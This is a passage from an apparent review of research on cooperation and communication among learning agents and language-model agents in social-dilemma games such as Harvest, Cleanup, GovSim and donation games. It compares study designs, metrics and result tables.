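$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

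The score is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. If an agent takes each of two actions half the time and always announces them with different symbols, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

The trained agents did seem to announce their actions. To test whether the messages mattered, the researchers trained other pairs in which a random symbol replaced every message before it arrived. They also tried giving each agent separate networks for messages and actions, and leaving the part that produces messages untrained. The table gives the results for games with two and four actions per player:

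| Training | Reward, two actions | Consistency, two actions | Reward, four actions | Consistency, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 0.51 |
| Messages replaced at random | 1.42 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.49 |
| Separate networks | 1.41 | 0.03 | 1.58 | 0.12 |
| Message output untrained | 1.39 | 0.17 | 1.65 | 0.43 |

Agents whose messages never arrived were just as consistent and earned about as much. The consistency was a by-product of using one network to produce both the action and the message. That network grouped situations by the action they called for, and the messages followed the same grouping even without training. With separate networks, most of the consistency disappeared. The messages were also redundant, because a separate network could predict the other player's action almost as well from the payoffs alone.

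Lowe and colleagues measured listening directly, using a metric called the causal influence of communication. They held the game fixed, substituted each possible message in turn and calculated how the receiver's action probabilities changed. The message had almost no effect in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight.

Correlating one agent's messages with the other's actions is not a reliable way to test whether the receiver uses the messages. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best reply. The best reply to the same message depends on the payoffs, so across many random games the receiver takes each action equally often after every message. The correlation is zero even though the receiver relies on the message each time. Changing the message while keeping the payoffs fixed would reveal this reliance.

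The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening if it processes a message, even if it then disregards the message, which is broader than defining listening by its effect on behaviour. Substituting messages cannot detect this kind of listening if the agent would disregard the alternatives too, so a researcher who adopts the broader definition would have to look inside the network.

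Reward can still help show whether agents communicate. If agents trained with a communication channel earn more reward than agents trained without one, Lowe and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the agents use the channel. Equal rewards do not rule out communication, because agents without a channel may coordinate by a learned convention instead. The comparison requires training both groups from scratch. Switching off the channel in a trained group can lower its reward even if the messages carried no information, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those they trained on.

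## Applying the measures to language-model agents

Most of the measures apply unchanged to language-model agents, because an event log has the same form whether a trained policy or a language model chose the actions. Language-model agents adapt differently, though, because their weights stay fixed during these experiments. Their behaviour changes over time only because the text they receive changes, for example when it includes their own notes from earlier play.

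Researchers therefore have no training curve like the one that showed the commons collapsing and recovering, and they compare successive rounds of play instead. The agents also don't start from random behaviour. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that language-model agents bring social reasoning from their original training, so experiments with them cannot show whether agents would discover cooperation from payoffs alone.

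For language-model agents, the prompt is another parameter to vary, because small changes to it can affect how much the agents cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates from earlier published results that presenting a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by 31 percentage points with the same payoffs. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents cooperated less when the prompt stated how different the players were instead of how similar. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the dilemma unchanged, yet average cooperation across five models varied by 15 points. Researchers who change a real incentive should therefore also reword the prompt while keeping incentives fixed, to check that the incentive has a larger effect than the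 wording.

Language models can also write down reasons for what they do, which gives researchers evidence that a deep Q-network cannot provide.

### Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues used such notes alongside behavioural measures. They built versions of Cleanup and Harvest whose rules the agents have to discover.

In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades. Agents must lighten a dark tile twice before they can clear it. Lightening and clearing waste both require tools, which an agent makes by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Four basic tools give 16 ordered pairs, and seven of these make a useful tool: five tools each clear light waste of one colour, one turns dark waste medium and one turns medium waste light. There are 16 × 15 × … × 10 = 57,657,600 ways to assign the seven tools to pairs.

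In OpenHarvest, apples have five colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, one hidden ranking orders the stages by reward and another orders them by how fast apples regrow after being eaten at that stage. Each of the ten rankings has 3! = 6 possible orders, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sets of rules. As in the original game, an eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby.

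Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same rules. Each sees an 11 × 11 area and cannot communicate or see the others' scores. After each trial the map resets, and each agent condenses its notes into a short list of lessons and plans for the next one. The software separately records the rules each agent has discovered. The researchers tested eight models in teams of five copies, with three seeds per game. Each seed has its own rules and map, so small differences between models could easily be due to which three seeds they faced.

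### Returns and orchard lifetime

In OpenHarvest, most models discovered a similar share of the payoffs but earned different amounts:

| Model | Payoffs known by the end | Apples eaten at their best stage | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
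| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

Most of Claude's lead came from better timing rather than restraint. Claude's agents earned 0.84 points per apple and DeepSeek's 0.62, which implies about 16 apples per agent for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek. Claude's agents ate only about 12% more apples but earned 35% more points from each.

Guo and colleagues measured restraint more directly by recording orchard lifetime, the step at which a team eats the last apple. No team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. The orchards of Claude's teams lasted much longer than the rest, but their lifetime peaked in the second trial and then fell. The other teams ate their last apple early in every trial. Because the measure depends on a single apple, a team that eats nearly everything by step 60 but overlooks one apple until step 300 gets a lifetime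 of 300.

Claude had the highest returns in both games and some of the lowest Gini coefficients, so its lead did not come from a few agents doing well at the others' expense. The weakest teams were the most unequal, partly because a very small number of apples cannot be shared evenly. If five agents eat only two apples between them, at least three get nothing and the Gini coefficient cannot be below 0.6.

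### Specialists and free-riders

In OpenCleanup, the effective number of cleaners fell between trial 2 and trial 5 for nearly every model, but total cleaning showed that the causes differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B cleaned about as much in both trials and their returns held steady or rose, which suggests that they had specialised. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free-riding. Trial 1 was excluded from the comparison because most teams spent between a fifth and a third of their steps in it exploring.

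Two models fit neither description. Like Claude, GLM-5.3-Flash cleaned only slightly less, but its returns fell. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, spread its cleaning more widely over time, apparently because its agents were still learning to use the tools.

Guo and colleagues calculated the effective number only from tiles cleared, so it also leaves out the work of lightening waste. In one GPT-6-Sol team, an agent saw one teammate turn four dark tiles medium, a second turn eleven medium tiles light and a third clear twelve light tiles. All three jobs were necessary, but counting only cleared tiles gives an effective number of 1, whereas counting all 27 improvements gives about 2.6. Some of the apparent concentration could therefore come from agents handling different stages of the cleaning.

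### One cooperator among four other models

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 play in a mixed team with one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies, and the models that cleaned the least gained the most.

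Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the river, to its own detriment. This may overstate a single agent's role, because in one of these runs Claude wrote in its notes that three of its four teammates lightened waste and that one of them also cleared some. Claude did much of the final step but relied on others for the earlier ones.

In OpenHarvest, Claude could not keep the mixed team from stripping the orchard as quickly as the other models' own teams did, and Claude's return fell to their level. Leaving an apple on the tree helps only if nobody else takes it, whereas cleaning a tile helps apples grow even if nobody else cleans. This fits the earlier Schelling diagrams, which showed fear in OpenHarvest but not in OpenCleanup. Agents could also fire a beam that sent a rival back to its starting area and froze it for 12 steps. One Claude agent used the beam on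 the worst offender and noted that one or two hits "did not stop it".

### What the agents' notes add

Event logs show that an agent stopped cleaning, and its notes suggest why. In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 tiles and ate none. The agent that ate the apples wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting", which looks like deliberate free-riding. A GPT-6-Sol agent also decided to leave the cleaning to others, but only after it had fired eight shots that cleared nothing. Its reason combines self-interest with lack of skill. A count of cleared tiles would be zero for both agents, so it would not distinguish between these reasons.

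The notes also help explain why Claude's orchards died sooner in later trials. After the first trial, one of its agents resolved never to take the last three apples of a patch. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because the others, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples. In the terms used for social dilemmas, their stated motive was fear rather than greed.

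*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested how far such statements can be trusted when language models play poker, where a program can check each step of the reasoning. When agents had to state their decision on a separate line, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against it in only 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. Extracting the decision from ordinary prose instead produced apparent contradictions in 26% of Haiku's cases, mostly because the prose also mentioned options the agent had rejected. Researchers could misread free-text notes in the same way.

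The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. One Haiku agent estimated its chance of winning at 42%, stated a rule that called for a raise above about 22%, and then called instead of raising. In a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, the decision contradicted the agent's own rule in this way, and it was nearly always more cautious than the rule. The share was 8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An agent's stated decision is good evidence of what it will do next, but its stated reasons are weaker evidence of why.

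Results from text-based grid worlds are also mixed. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changes in an agent's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. But when they moved the reasoning from one decision into another and forced the agent to choose, its choice followed the transplanted reasoning. The reasoning text therefore affects behaviour, even if it isn't a complete and accurate account of what causes that behaviour.

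Plans for a whole trial are less reliable evidence than a decision about the next move. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent in OpenCleanup wrote a note planning to make a tool quickly and clear a particular strip of waste, but it cleared nothing in that trial. It may have changed its mind or failed to carry out the plan, and it is impossible to tell which from the note alone.

Agents in *OpenSocialJax* reread their notes in the next trial, so the notes can influence behaviour as well as describe it. An agent that writes "let others clean" may then harvest partly because it has read that advice. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) avoids this in its own Cleanup game by asking agents to write down a private strategy that they never see again. A researcher could also delete or replace one lesson in the notes and replay the trial. If cleaning changes, the lesson was a cause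 of the behaviour.

### Groups of hundreds

Calling a model for every action makes large groups expensive to simulate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked three models to describe strategies in words and then turn them into code, which can play any number of games. They varied the prompt, using "collective" instructions for half the strategies and "selfish" ones for the other half, each with four synonyms so that no single word determined the result. This produced 9,216 strategies for three games, each played for 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256.

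The public goods game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players take a little or a lot from a shared stock that regrows. The researchers scale total reward from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best), a scale that ordinary efficiency scores lack.

They also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, and tend to copy users with higher payoffs. This gives the population a learning curve even though no model learns. After 2,000 generations the results were:

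| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | "Collective" users, groups of 4 | "Collective" users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues conclude that larger groups carry a greater risk of poor outcomes. But group size also changed the incentives. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 2/*n* to the contributor, who therefore loses a net 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Raising the multiplier from 2 to 32 in the larger group would keep the loss at 0.5 and show how much of the collapse comes from size itself.

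The study also shows how an average cooperation rate can mislead. The researchers tested each strategy on every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated in 14% of these cases, not far above 8% for Claude's and 9% for GPT's, yet groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies achieved good welfare in the public goods game. These strategies cooperated far more than the others until the final round, when they defected. The average barely reflects this earlier cooperation because 4,096 of the 5,461 possible histories lead into the final round, giving that round 75% of the weight.

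### Elected leaders

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which language-model agents harvest a shared resource and discuss how to manage it. Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to this simulation. Four candidates, whose prompts range from altruistic to competitive, propose harvesting policies, and the other agents vote. All agents then harvest privately, after which the elected leader reports the results and opens a discussion.

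Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than leaderless groups and survived 129% longer. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful, over at most six cycles:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
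| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

The stock starts at 100 units, so a group that takes everything at once still harvests 100. The leaderless total of 118 is therefore close to complete failure. A permanent prosocial leader did better than elected leaders on every measure. Elections beat fixed leaders only on average, because the fixed leaders include competitive and individualistic ones whom the voters would usually reject. The main benefit of elections here seems to be avoiding a bad leader.

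Elected and leaderless groups differ in more than whether they have a leader. In an eight-agent elected group, four agents are candidates with their own social motives, and they harvest too, whereas a leaderless group has only neutral agents. Leaders also see everyone's true harvest and report on it. Choosing the leader at random from the same four candidates each cycle would isolate the effect of voting.

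Faulkner and colleagues also measured influence by counting how often agents mentioned a candidate or invited it to speak. Competitive candidates, who often got no votes, did not score significantly lower than prosocial ones. These counts are weak evidence of influence, since agents may mention a candidate to criticise it. A better test would measure whether agents' harvests move towards the candidate's proposals.

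### Gossip and reputation

*Gossip Agents* is a useful comparison because it studies reputation in Harvest with deep Q-networks instead of language models. Each of its ten agents forms opinions of the agents it sees. Leaving one of the last two visible apples improves an agent's reputation, while eating one or firing at an agent in good standing damages it. The paper varies how far opinions spread: not at all, to agents within five squares, or to everyone.

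Without reputation, the average return peaked at about 67 and then fell to about 50 as agents learned to strip the orchard. It exceeded 110 in all three versions with reputation. Spreading opinions to everyone gave the highest return and sustainability but the lowest equality, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target everywhere. Local gossip kept most of the gains without the loss of equality. Punishment accuracy, the share of hits that landed on agents with a negative reputation, was highest when everyone shared opinions.

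The improvement is less surprising because the agents receive their reputation, which runs from −1 to 1, as extra reward at every step. A perfect reputation therefore gives as much reward per step as eating an apple. The researchers also wrote the rules that determine which behaviour improves an agent's reputation. Comparing the three versions gives better evidence about gossip, because they differ only in how opinions spread.

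Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave language-model agents no such bonus. In their donation game, a donor can give up some of its payoff to give a stranger a larger benefit, and no two agents meet more than once. With gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor. When the game had no fixed end, gossip raised the cooperation rate from 36% to 99% for GPT-4o Mini and from 0% to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. The Gini coefficient for DeepSeek's agents was zero in both conditions, because they all earned nothing without gossip and the same amount with it.

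In their written reflections, cooperative agents cited reputation and future rewards. Zhu and colleagues could test this explanation by changing how much the future mattered. When the game had a known end, so that reputation eventually lost its value, the reasoning models mostly stopped cooperating, even when agents could gossip. Some chat models kept cooperating, although their reputation could no longer earn back what they gave up. When the game had no fixed end, cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. The reasoning models' behaviour therefore supports the reasons they gave, but the chat models' cooperation needs another explanation.
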